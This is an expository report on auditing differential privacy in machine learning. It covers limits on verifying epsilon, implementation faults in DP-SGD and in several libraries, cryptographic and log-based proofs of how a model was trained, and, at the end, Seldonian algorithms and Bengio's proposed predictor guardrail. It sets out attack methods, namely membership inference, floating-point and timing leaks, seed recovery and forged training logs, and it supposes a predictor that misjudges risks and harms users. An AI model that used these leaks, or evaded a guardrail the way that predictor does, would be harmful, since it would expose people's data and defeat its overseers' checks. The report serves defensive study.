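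Researchers disagree about how much further one-run audits can go. Keinan and colleagues expect interference to remain a serious limit on audits of DP-SGD, while Annamalai and colleagues think a tight audit is possible despite the known obstacles. The best result Annamalai and colleagues list, about 4.5 of 8, does not settle the question because better canaries could raise it.

### Why passing an audit cannot confirm epsilon

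An audit can refute a claimed epsilon but never confirm it. If an adversary exceeds the limit that epsilon sets on its success by more than chance can explain, either the claim is false or the software does not match the proof. Audits have exposed real faults this way. If the adversary stays within the limit, a better adversary might still have exceeded it.

An audit that finds no violation does not assure clients, at the chosen level of confidence, that the software keeps its guarantee, although Annamalai and colleagues write in their survey that it can. A confidence level of 95 per cent limits how often an audit reports a violation in a sound algorithm, but not how often it misses one in a faulty algorithm. An auditor who guessed at random would almost never report a false violation, but would pass nearly every algorithm. Annamalai and colleagues recognise that a procedure which approves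 everything would satisfy their basic definition of an audit, which is one reason they also ask for tightness. But an auditor can check tightness only where the true epsilon is already known.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that a verifier who can run an algorithm on any dataset, but cannot look inside it, can never verify a guarantee with delta equal to zero, however many runs they make. Suppose an algorithm behaves identically on two neighbouring datasets, except that it has a tiny chance of printing a person's name on one and never prints it on the other. No finite epsilon satisfies the guarantee for this algorithm. Yet for any number of runs, the chance could be small enough that the name would probably never appear.

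A positive delta makes verification possible in principle, because the verifier may ignore sufficiently rare outputs. But to detect an error of size alpha in delta, the verifier needs at least on the order of 1/alpha² training runs on each dataset, or about 10 billion for an error of 0.00001. The required number of runs also grows with the number of possible outputs, and a neural network's weights can take a vast number of values. DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the verifier would have to repeat the test for all of them.

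Gilbert and McMillan also proved a more general result, that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a certain number of runs is enough to verify a guarantee, then for any algorithm that clearly violates it, the same number is enough to tell some pair of neighbouring datasets apart. When the guarantee is strict, even an algorithm that clearly violates it may reveal very little per run, so an attacker would need many runs to tell the datasets apart. The verifier needs at least as many, so outsiders can verify only weak guarantees with few runs.

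Audits that use ordinary records have a further weakness, because a good guess depends on knowing what such records usually look like. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, measured how much an attacker must know in a simple case. An algorithm publishes the average of n records plus noise, and rho is the size of the noise relative to the spread of a single record. An attacker who knows the population only through sample records needs on the order of

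n + n² · rho²

of them to do as well as one who knows the population exactly. With 10,000 training records and rho = 0.1, that is about a million samples, a hundred times the size of the training set.

Existing attacks use about as many reference records as there are training records, and only to set the threshold for guessing that a record was in the training data. More reference records would not help them. The theorem shows that an attack that also learns how the measurements in a record vary together can succeed where these fail. An audit based on existing attacks may therefore find little leakage even when a better-informed attacker could find a great deal. The proof concerns averages, and nobody has shown that the gap is as large for neural networks. The result also depends on the attacker not already knowing how the measurements vary together. An attacker who does know needs far fewer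 samples, sometimes only one.

Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier has to accept a weaker guarantee, which may fail for rare outputs and unusual datasets, or the developer has to describe the algorithm in detail. The description reduces the number of runs needed, even if the verifier does not trust it. For approximate DP, the number of runs then grows with the square root of the number of possible outputs instead of almost in proportion to it. That helps with a small table of statistics, but a neural network would still need far too many runs. Someone who wants to confirm an epsilon for DP-SGD therefore has to check the proof, the code and the record of training.

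## Faults found in software that claimed differential privacy

Researchers who checked the proofs and code behind published epsilon values have repeatedly found that the stated guarantee did not hold. In most of these cases, the theorem was correct for the algorithm as described, but the code implemented a slightly different one.

### Noise that was too small

Backpropagation Clipping, published in 2022 with open-source code, is a variant of DP-SGD that limits each example's influence separately in every layer of the network. Its developers reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits at an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) noted in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that this result outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30, and decided to audit the method.

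Auditors tested a claimed epsilon of 0.21 using an image of a digit, which they gave a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4.922 per cent of the models trained with the image and 0.174 per cent of the others. The ratio of these rates is about 28, while an epsilon of 0.21 allows only about 1.23. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, epsilon had to be above 2.79.

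The team chose the image and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded, so their result avoids the selection bias that inflates the results of many audits. They trained over 250,000 models in all, but say that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

The error arose because the program averaged the loss over each batch, which divided every example's gradient by the batch size before clipping. The developers had set the noise as if the division came after clipping, where it would have reduced each example's maximum influence. With 4,096 images in a batch, the noise was 4,096 times too small. One attack showed that epsilon was at least 2.79, but the true value is probably far higher.

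The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that a batch's gradient is never longer than the number of examples times the most that one example is supposed to contribute. The original code failed this check.

### Batches that were shuffled

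The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that batches are drawn independently at random, which is called Poisson sampling. These batches vary in size, which is awkward for machine-learning software, and drawing them requires random access to a dataset that may not fit in memory. Most developers shuffle the data instead, but still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues mentioned this mismatch in 2016, and for years people treated it as negligible.

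*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much epsilon differs between Poisson sampling and shuffling in a simplified version of DP-SGD that passes through the data once in 10,000 steps. At sigma = 0.5 and delta = 0.000001, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. If delta is negligible, the limit on an attacker's true-positive rate rises from about 7 times the false-positive rate with Poisson sampling to almost 60,000 times with shuffling. Cutting the data into batches without shuffling gives an epsilon of about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. At sigma = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

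Shuffling leaks more in such cases because each example appears exactly once per pass, in a batch of known size. Suppose one person's example adds 1 to the sum of its batch and every other example subtracts 1. In batches of 100, the sum before noise is added is −98 for the batch with that person's example and −100 for every other batch. An attacker can therefore use the other examples to help find the right batch. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples give no information about where the person's example is, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that a whole pass never uses it.

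Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, examined 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. They ran a simplified algorithm with these settings and shuffled batches, and let the attacker control every gradient. In about two-thirds of the settings, the audited epsilon was substantially higher than the one calculated for Poisson sampling. These were the largest gaps for each dataset:

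| Dataset | Epsilon for Poisson sampling | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

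One of the two papers stated that its models used shuffled batches. The other did not mention shuffling, and the team found it by reading the code.

Weaker attackers found much less. The team also trained small image classifiers and let the attacker insert one artificial gradient into each batch. With a claimed epsilon of 1, the audit showed that the true value was at least 3.46 for batches of 100, but its lower bound for batches of 1,000 was only 0.96, which did not reveal a violation. When the attacker could insert only the target's own gradient, the audit never found a violation in these tests. This weaker attack gives tight results for Poisson sampling, so an auditor might reasonably have relied on it and passed software whose guarantee was false.

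Some programs depart further from the proof by shuffling only within small sections of the data, or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured at least 0.29 for shuffling within sections of 1,000 records and 1.00 for shuffling finished batches. They found code that shuffles finished batches in about 290 public files. Most of these were written for training without DP, so they have no privacy guarantee to weaken, but a developer who adds DP to such code may inherit the problem.

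A developer who shuffles can report the epsilon for unshuffled batches, because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling never weakens that guarantee. However, that epsilon is often unattractively high. The alternative is Poisson sampling, but according to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), nobody was known to have used it to train on massive datasets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still describes practical implementations as using shuffling.

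### Faults inside software libraries

An audit of a finished model can show that something is wrong without showing where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, describe a "gray-box" test that examines a running program's internal values. It works because private data should affect the rest of the program only through the functions that add noise.

The tester runs the program on one dataset and records the inputs and outputs of each noise function. The tester then runs it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random choices, but replaces each noise function's output with the recorded one. Everything outside the noise functions should be identical in both runs. If a value or a decision there differs, private data has reached a part of the program that should not depend on it.

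The test also compares the inputs to each noise function. The program declares a sensitivity, the most that one record can change an input, and sets the noise accordingly. In the paper's example, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. Datasets of three and four records produce inputs of 6 and 8, so the true sensitivity is at least 2. The test finds this error in two runs instead of thousands. A tester who does not trust a noise function can run it many times on its own and estimate its privacy loss statistically.

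The team tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. Eight of the libraries had faults:

| Library | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Calculated a covariance from the original data instead of the version with extreme values limited |
| Diffprivlib | Set the noise for linear regression from only one end of a feature's range, and took the list of classes for logistic regression from the private data |
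| Private-PGM | Understated how far one record can move a score |
| Synthcity | Let an unprotected value decide what the program did next, and added no noise at all under one setting |
| MOSTLY AI | Ran two calculations that each used the full epsilon but counted only one, and let private data decide which calculations to run |
| dpmm | Took the range of possible values from the private data |
| Opacus | Used the exact size of the dataset, which is private under the add-or-remove definition |
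| SmartNoise SQL | Used a wrong formula that overstated the privacy loss |

These faults differ greatly in severity. The fault in Synthcity can release a value with no protection, and the one in MOSTLY AI can double the true epsilon. The fault in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, matters mainly for small datasets, and the one in SmartNoise SQL leaks nothing.

Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each implementation after finding one fault, so there may be others. A clean result applies only to the datasets and program paths they tested. They reported the faults to the libraries' maintainers and allowed 60 days for repairs before publishing details. They promised to add the outcomes to the paper, which lists no repairs so far. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it was still present.

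### Numbers that a computer cannot store

Proofs often assume that noise can take any real value, but a computer can store only some of them. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the resulting gaps between possible outputs can reveal private data. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues described a related flaw in diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, whose developers had already added protections against such attacks. When these programs add noise to a count of 1, every result is a multiple of 2^−53, but when they add it to 0, the result is the noise itself, which may be a finer fraction. A finer fraction therefore reveals that the count was not 1. At a claimed epsilon of 1, about a quarter of outputs revealed this, so the guarantee could hold only with a delta of about one quarter. The maintainers acknowledged the flaw in late 2021.

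*Are We There Yet?* (2021) reports floating-point attacks on DP-SGD that succeeded up to 92.56 per cent of the time. A common remedy is to draw noise from evenly spaced values, but the time a program takes to draw the noise can then reveal its size. A timing attack succeeded in up to 99.65 per cent of cases. Cebere and colleagues also note that most DP libraries use standard random number generators whose output is determined by a seed. Anyone who learned the seed could recalculate the noise and subtract it.

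These flaws also limit tools that check privacy automatically as a programmer writes code. Annamalai and colleagues point out in their survey of audits that such tools don't check the basic noise functions, where floating-point faults occur.

### Proofs that were wrong

Sometimes the program matched the published algorithm, but the proof was wrong. The sparse vector technique answers a long series of questions by reporting only whether each answer is above or below a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to each answer, and stops after c answers above the threshold. Any number of "below" replies adds almost nothing to the privacy loss.

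In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) analysed six versions of the technique. Their own version and one from Dwork and Roth's textbook were private as claimed, but the other four were not. Three had no finite epsilon. The fourth, as its designers used it, had an epsilon (1 + 3c)/4 times the stated one. They set the parameter c between 50 and 400, so the true epsilon was about 38 to 300 times the stated one.

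One faulty version adds noise to the threshold but not to the answers. Suppose the threshold is 0, and two questions have the answers 0 and 1 on one dataset but 1 and 0 on its neighbour. The program can reply "below, above" on the first dataset if the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. It can never give that reply on the neighbour, because the noisy threshold would have to be above 1 and no higher than 0. Anyone who sees the reply therefore knows which of the two datasets the program used.

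The faulty proofs compared neighbouring datasets by shifting the threshold slightly. Raising it accounts for the replies of "below", and lowering it accounts for the replies of "above". Each argument works alone, but a series containing both replies would require the threshold to move both ways at once. Lyu and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier paper that had exposed some of these errors. Its argument implied that a version that is in fact private was not. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) addresses the risk of such mistakes with a computer-checked proof for one version of the technique.

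### Whether precise claims expose faults

Defenders of DP can reply that researchers found these faults because the claims were precise. If the developers of Backpropagation Clipping had said only that their method protected privacy, a ratio of 28 would not have contradicted that claim. The gray-box test likewise needs a declared sensitivity to compare with the measured one.

The reply is sound, but a precise claim does not ensure that anyone will check it. Eight years passed between the first mention of shuffled batches and the calculation by Chua and colleagues, and floating-point flaws were still turning up in libraries nearly a decade after Mironov's attack. People who choose software by its accuracy at a given epsilon may also favour faulty programs, because adding too little noise makes results more accurate. Backpropagation Clipping looked like a breakthrough for this reason. Lyu and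 colleagues conclude that several papers' reported gains from the sparse vector technique were invalid, since a correct version would have been much less accurate.

Access to the code mattered as much as the precision of the claim. Tramèr and colleagues write that their analysis would have been significantly more complicated without the code, and the gray-box test cannot be run without it. If a developer publishes an equally precise epsilon but keeps its code secret, outsiders have to test the claim by attacking the finished model. Even a stronger attacker, who could watch every update and insert a gradient, missed the shuffling fault.

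## Proving to outsiders how a model was trained

A developer that keeps its code secret can still try to prove that it ran the algorithm it describes. If the developer is dishonest, outsiders may have no other way to check. Gilbert and McMillan showed that testing an algorithm's outputs for DP takes an enormous number of training runs. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) later proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that every DP training algorithm has a counterpart that offers no DP guarantee but that no efficient test of outputs can distinguish from the original. Even an auditor who picks the datasets and runs the training as many times as is feasible therefore can't be certain that the algorithm is DP. The theorem concerns trainers who set out to deceive, so statistical audits are still useful for finding honest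 mistakes, such as adding too little noise.

### Certified differential privacy

Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms*, defined what a proof of privacy should achieve. A prover, who holds the data, exchanges messages with a verifier while the algorithm runs. The exchange is certified DP if it meets three conditions:

1. If both sides follow the rules, the algorithm satisfies DP and the verifier accepts.
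2. If the verifier breaks the rules to pry, it still learns nothing about the data beyond what DP allows, however much computing power it has.
3. If the prover cheats, the verifier rejects with a probability proportional to the violation.

Under the third condition, if the verifier rejects a cheating prover with probability gamma, the prover's algorithm still satisfies DP with the same epsilon and with delta increased by at most e^epsilon · gamma. At epsilon = 1, a prover who accepts a 1 per cent risk of rejection can add up to 0.027 to delta. That is far more than researchers usually tolerate, so the condition works mainly as a deterrent. A prover who publishes everyone's records in every run will almost certainly be caught, but one who does so in only one run out of a hundred probably won't be. No protocol can prevent the violation itself, because the prover has the data and could post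 it online.

### Sealed values and shared coin flips

The verifier has to check calculations on data and noise that it must not see. Two cryptographic tools make this possible. A commitment fixes a value so that the trainer cannot change it later and the verifier cannot read it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about committed values is true and reveals nothing else. With both tools, the trainer can show that a gradient is no longer than the clipping threshold without revealing the gradient.

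Noise is harder, because neither side can safely choose it. The prover might pick small values to make the results more accurate, and a verifier who knew the noise could subtract it. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues have the two sides generate it together. The prover commits to a random bit without revealing it, and the verifier then announces another. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Only the prover knows this result, and it is random as long as either side chose its bit at random. Adding up many such results gives noise of the right size.

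This takes very little time for simple statistics. After setup, the prototype answered a counting query on a census sample of 7,000 people in 1.6 milliseconds, and the verifier checked the answer in 0.038 milliseconds.

### Replaying DP-SGD inside a proof

Training takes many more calculations than counting. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, built the first zero-knowledge proof for DP-SGD. The trainer commits to the dataset and, together with the auditor, to a random seed. It then has to prove that at every step it

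- drew the batch from the committed data, using the agreed seed;
- computed each example's gradient correctly and clipped it;
- added noise of the agreed size;
- updated the parameters with the result.

It must also prove that it took the agreed number of steps. The calculation of epsilon assumes all of this.

A verifier cannot know that a gradient is correct unless the proof includes computing it, so the proof repeats the whole training run. This is slow because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas these proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers and must account for every intermediate value.

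In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shamsabadi and colleagues, training took 225 steps with 1,024 images each, or 230,400 gradients. At about 1.5 seconds each, the gradients accounted for 94 of the roughly 100 hours the proof took. The resulting model was 91 per cent accurate with an epsilon of 0.55, but it was only a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of numbers describing each image. A neural network trained on public images had produced those numbers, and the proof did not cover that network's training.

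*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to neural networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. The method proves each training step separately and folds the proofs into one of about 4 kilobytes, which a verifier can check in a few milliseconds however long the training lasted. The trainer's work still grows with every example. For the largest network, that work took about 8 seconds per image on one processor core, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take nearly five days.

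### Checking the answer instead of the steps

To check that 1.414 is close to the square root of 2, one can square it, without knowing how anyone found it. Bell, Thudi and colleagues apply the same idea to training. Their method needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, as it is in logistic regression. It goes as follows:

1. Split the n records into about log2(n) parts, containing a half, a quarter, an eighth of the data and so on.
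2. On the first part, find parameters that nearly minimise the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The trainer may use any method.
3. Commit to these parameters and prove in zero knowledge that the gradient there is close to zero.
4. Add noise that both sides generated together, then repeat on the next part, starting from the noisy parameters and using a stronger penalty.

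The penalty makes the bowl steeper, so a point where the gradient is almost zero must lie close to the bottom, and changing one record can't move the bottom far. Let L be the greatest length of one record's gradient, k the number of parts, and eta a number that shrinks as the penalty grows. Changing one record moves the bottom by at most 2 · L · eta, and the test in step 3 ensures that the trainer's solution is within L · eta / k of the bottom. The solutions for two neighbouring datasets therefore differ by at most 2 · L · eta · (1 + 1/k), however the trainer reached them, and the noise is large enough to hide a difference of that size.

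The verifier checks one gradient per record, or n gradients for n records. In the hardest convex problems, the fastest known private training methods need on the order of n^1.5 gradients. In a test on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, verification took about 3 hours on a laptop. The earlier method took about 100 hours on the same collection.

The improvement is smaller than those two figures suggest. The earlier proof covered 225,280 gradients, so the new one checks just over a quarter as many. It also used smaller inputs (784 pixels instead of 3,969 computed features) and different hardware. Verification takes less work than training only if work is counted in gradients. Training the MNIST model took less than 20 seconds on a graphics card, because ordinary training does not need the slow arithmetic of a proof.

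The method is still far from working on a language model. The MNIST model distinguished zeros from other digits using 784 pixel values, while VaultGemma has a billion parameters. Verification time is proportional to the number of records, so 100 million records of the same size would take the laptop about seven months. The more basic obstacle is that a neural network's loss isn't convex. It has many valleys, so a gradient near zero doesn't show that the trainer is close to the lowest point, and one record might send training into a different valley. The method could work for the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed. It can also certify approximate unlearning for suitable convex models, which nobody can establish from the weights alone.

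### Proofs for language models

Most of the proof systems for language models that Xia and colleagues list prove that a particular model produced a given answer, not how the model was trained. Two of the listed systems prove training steps, but only for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In one of them, proving one step for a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop could check the proof for the whole run in about a fifth of a second.

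These systems do not prove that training was differentially private. Such a proof would have to cover a separate clipped gradient for every example, and VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each. Even at the 8 seconds per example that Abdolmaleki and colleagues needed for a network about 90 times smaller than VaultGemma, proving one training step would take one processor core about seven weeks.

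Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving full training takes too much computation to be practical for language models, and instead prove a trained model's test score. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted. This is a guarantee about a trained model, and no score can establish an epsilon.

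### Training logs and spot checks

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to log the training run and let a verifier repeat parts of it. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data and settings it used in between. The verifier repeats the steps that changed the weights most and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that repeating every step would amount to training the model again, and that developers may not want to reveal their intermediate weights.

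Proof-of-learning has not worked well against dishonest trainers. *SEDULity* (2025) describes later work in which researchers produced false logs that passed the check and took much less computation than honest training. Others concluded that nobody can build a robust check without understanding deep learning better.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focused on which data went into a model. In its protocol, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance. The verifier then checks whether a saved version of the model does unusually well on the examples it has just seen, as it should because models temporarily overfit. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a model can overfit to all the declared data and still have trained on other data that the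 trainer did not declare.

Liu and Sharma's own system records a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and replays randomly chosen steps during training. It lengthened training by at most 19 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters. Spot checks are better at exposing widespread cheating than a single false step. If the system replays 1 per cent of steps, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps escapes detection about 5 per cent of the time, but one who falsifies a single step escapes 99 per cent of the time. Spot checks may therefore be good enough for a claim about which data a model mostly learned from, but they are less reassuring for DP, where one step without noise could expose someone.

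The low overhead also depends on trust. The program that keeps the record runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. With trusted hardware, outsiders rely on a chip maker instead. A sealed area of the processor runs the training program and signs a statement of what it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but users have to trust the vendor and how it built the sealed area. Several companies can also run the same computation and have a referee settle any disagreement. That works if at least one company is honest, but it multiplies the cost of training. Full cryptographic proofs are too slow for large models, so for now outsiders who want evidence about how one was trained have to trust a chip, a program or another company.

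### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the trainer ran an algorithm does not establish that the algorithm has the stated epsilon. Shamsabadi and colleagues' system proves that the trainer shuffled its data, but it calculates epsilon with a method that assumes independently drawn batches. Researchers later found the same mismatch to be serious in other DP-SGD programs. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that switching to independent batches would add almost no overhead. They treat the correctness of the privacy calculation as outside the proof's scope.

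A proof of a single training run also does not cover the runs before it. A trainer could try many settings on the private data and prove only the last run, which would hide the privacy loss from tuning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues do not certify the choice of settings, and Bell, Thudi and colleagues leave open whether anyone can verify private tuning efficiently.

The trainer also chooses the data, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that assumptions about that data are hard to validate. A hospital that holds many records about each patient could prove a small epsilon per record, but the guarantee for each patient would be much weaker. The proof would be just as valid if the hospital had obtained the records illegally or if the model were useless to doctors.

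The trainer can also prove the answers to some questions about the data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the trainer commits to the dataset, proves that training on it produced the model, and later answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. An auditor could find out whether the dataset contains a particular medical record without seeing any of the others. To find out whether the patient agreed to its use, the auditor would still have to examine consent forms and contracts.

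## Whether safety can be guaranteed as a property of training

A cryptographic proof that a developer ran DP-SGD is useful because a theorem limits how much the resulting models can reveal. A proof that a developer followed some safety procedure would be just as useful if a theorem limited the harm that the resulting models could do. Researchers have tried to establish such a theorem in several ways.

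### What makes the privacy theorem possible

The inequality that defines differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs and holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to decide which disclosures would hurt a patient. A safety guarantee has to rule out harmful outputs in particular, and proving one requires first defining harm.

Privacy also has an obvious baseline, the same algorithm run without the patient's record, whereas safety has several. For example, medical advice from a chatbot might be better than no advice and worse than a doctor's.

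Adding noise can also always provide privacy. Once clipping has limited how much one record can affect the result, enough noise will hide that effect, and an algorithm that ignores its data altogether has an epsilon of 0. Noise does not make a program safe in the same way, since one that picks insulin doses at random is perfectly private but could kill someone.

### Training algorithms that can refuse to return a model

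Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, leave the definition of harm to the user. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g, which is positive for any model that behaves unacceptably, and a limit delta on how often the algorithm may return such a model. An algorithm a is Seldonian if

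Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − delta,

where D is the training data and a(D) is the model. This delta is unrelated to the one in differential privacy, and the probability has a different source. Differential privacy treats the data as fixed and considers the algorithm's random choices. Here the data are a random sample, and the algorithm need not make any random choices. The guarantee concerns behaviour in the population that the sample came from, so it may not hold if the model later meets different cases.

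The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is zero or below. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The safety test needs separate data because the algorithm chose its candidate because it did well on the first part of the data. Suppose the user wants at most 5 per cent of decisions to cause harm, sets delta at 5 per cent, and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. With 1,000 held-out cases, the inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate, so a candidate that causes harm in 1 per cent of them has an upper limit of 4.9 per cent and passes. With 500 cases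 it adds 5.5 points, so the algorithm rejects even a candidate with no failures. A sharper test would need less data. By the rule of three, 500 cases with no failures give an upper limit of 0.6 per cent.

Thomas and his co-authors tried the method on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm learned from days of treatment under an existing dosing rule, and g measured how much more low blood sugar a new rule would cause than the old one. The old rule stayed in place whenever the algorithm found no solution. An ordinary algorithm often returned rules that caused more low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a rule in 200 trials, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. Having no failures in 200 trials rules out a failure rate above about 1.5 per cent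 within the simulator, at 95 per cent confidence.

In another experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent. The probability is approximate because these versions assume that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is only nearly true.

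A refusal to return a model counts as a success under this guarantee. If every candidate an algorithm proposes is unacceptable, the safety test can still pass up to 5 per cent of them by chance, and every model the algorithm returns will be unacceptable. A patient who receives a new dosing rule therefore can't be 95 per cent sure that it is acceptable without knowing how good the candidates usually are.

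The guarantee is a property of the training algorithm, but it comes from testing one finished candidate model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained. The safety test alone would still work on such a model, given fresh data, but the tester could only reject a model that failed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that learn from people's ratings of their answers. The held-out data then have to represent what people will ask, which is hard to ensure because attackers choose their own prompts. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harms the user never considered, a limitation that matters a great deal for a general-purpose chatbot, though little for an insulin calculator.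 Even for harms the user did consider, nobody can in general guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of their paper.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove a theorem about a much more capable system, called Scientist AI. The system would estimate the probability that a statement is true and have no goals of its own. The paper sets out requirements for the system but does not present a working version.

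The training data would distinguish facts from claims. A sentence on a website would be recorded as "this author claimed X", and the predictor would estimate separately whether X is true. This is meant to stop it from adopting the goals that people express in their writing. Training would push the predictor's estimates towards those that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset. In deployment, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

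The guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates those risks. Bengio and his co-authors call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm above a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers.

To state the theorem, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. At every step of training,

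Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The proof is short. After any amount of training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C · R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most C · R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

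They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each user. To cause this harm, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments as safe. If each of these errors were made by 1 per cent of the predictors in a band, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20000.

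Errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same weights for every answer. A predictor that underrated a whole kind of harm could make thousands of these mistakes together. The paper presents independence only as an illustration, and replies that such broad errors would tend to change the loss and so put the predictor in a different band. But R is the largest share in any band, so moving the dangerous predictors to another band does not remove them from the bound. A refined version treats each band separately. Even so, the paper acknowledges that it does not formally establish that dangerous predictors are rare for specific scenarios.

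The case for a small C is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers could not even use such outcomes to choose between saved versions of the model. Bengio and colleagues give this condition a mathematical form. Suppose predictions can nudge a number up or down a line, and futures that mirror each other around 0 are equally likely beforehand. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it to −5 in the same way. It can still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how many such symmetries the situation has.

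Without a reward for consequences, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, but it could favour them by accident if some feature that lowers the loss happened to be correlated with danger. C measures the size of this accidental effect, which the theorem assumes is limited. The reasoning does not apply to current chatbots, because developers train them partly by rewarding answers for their effect on the people or programs that rate them.

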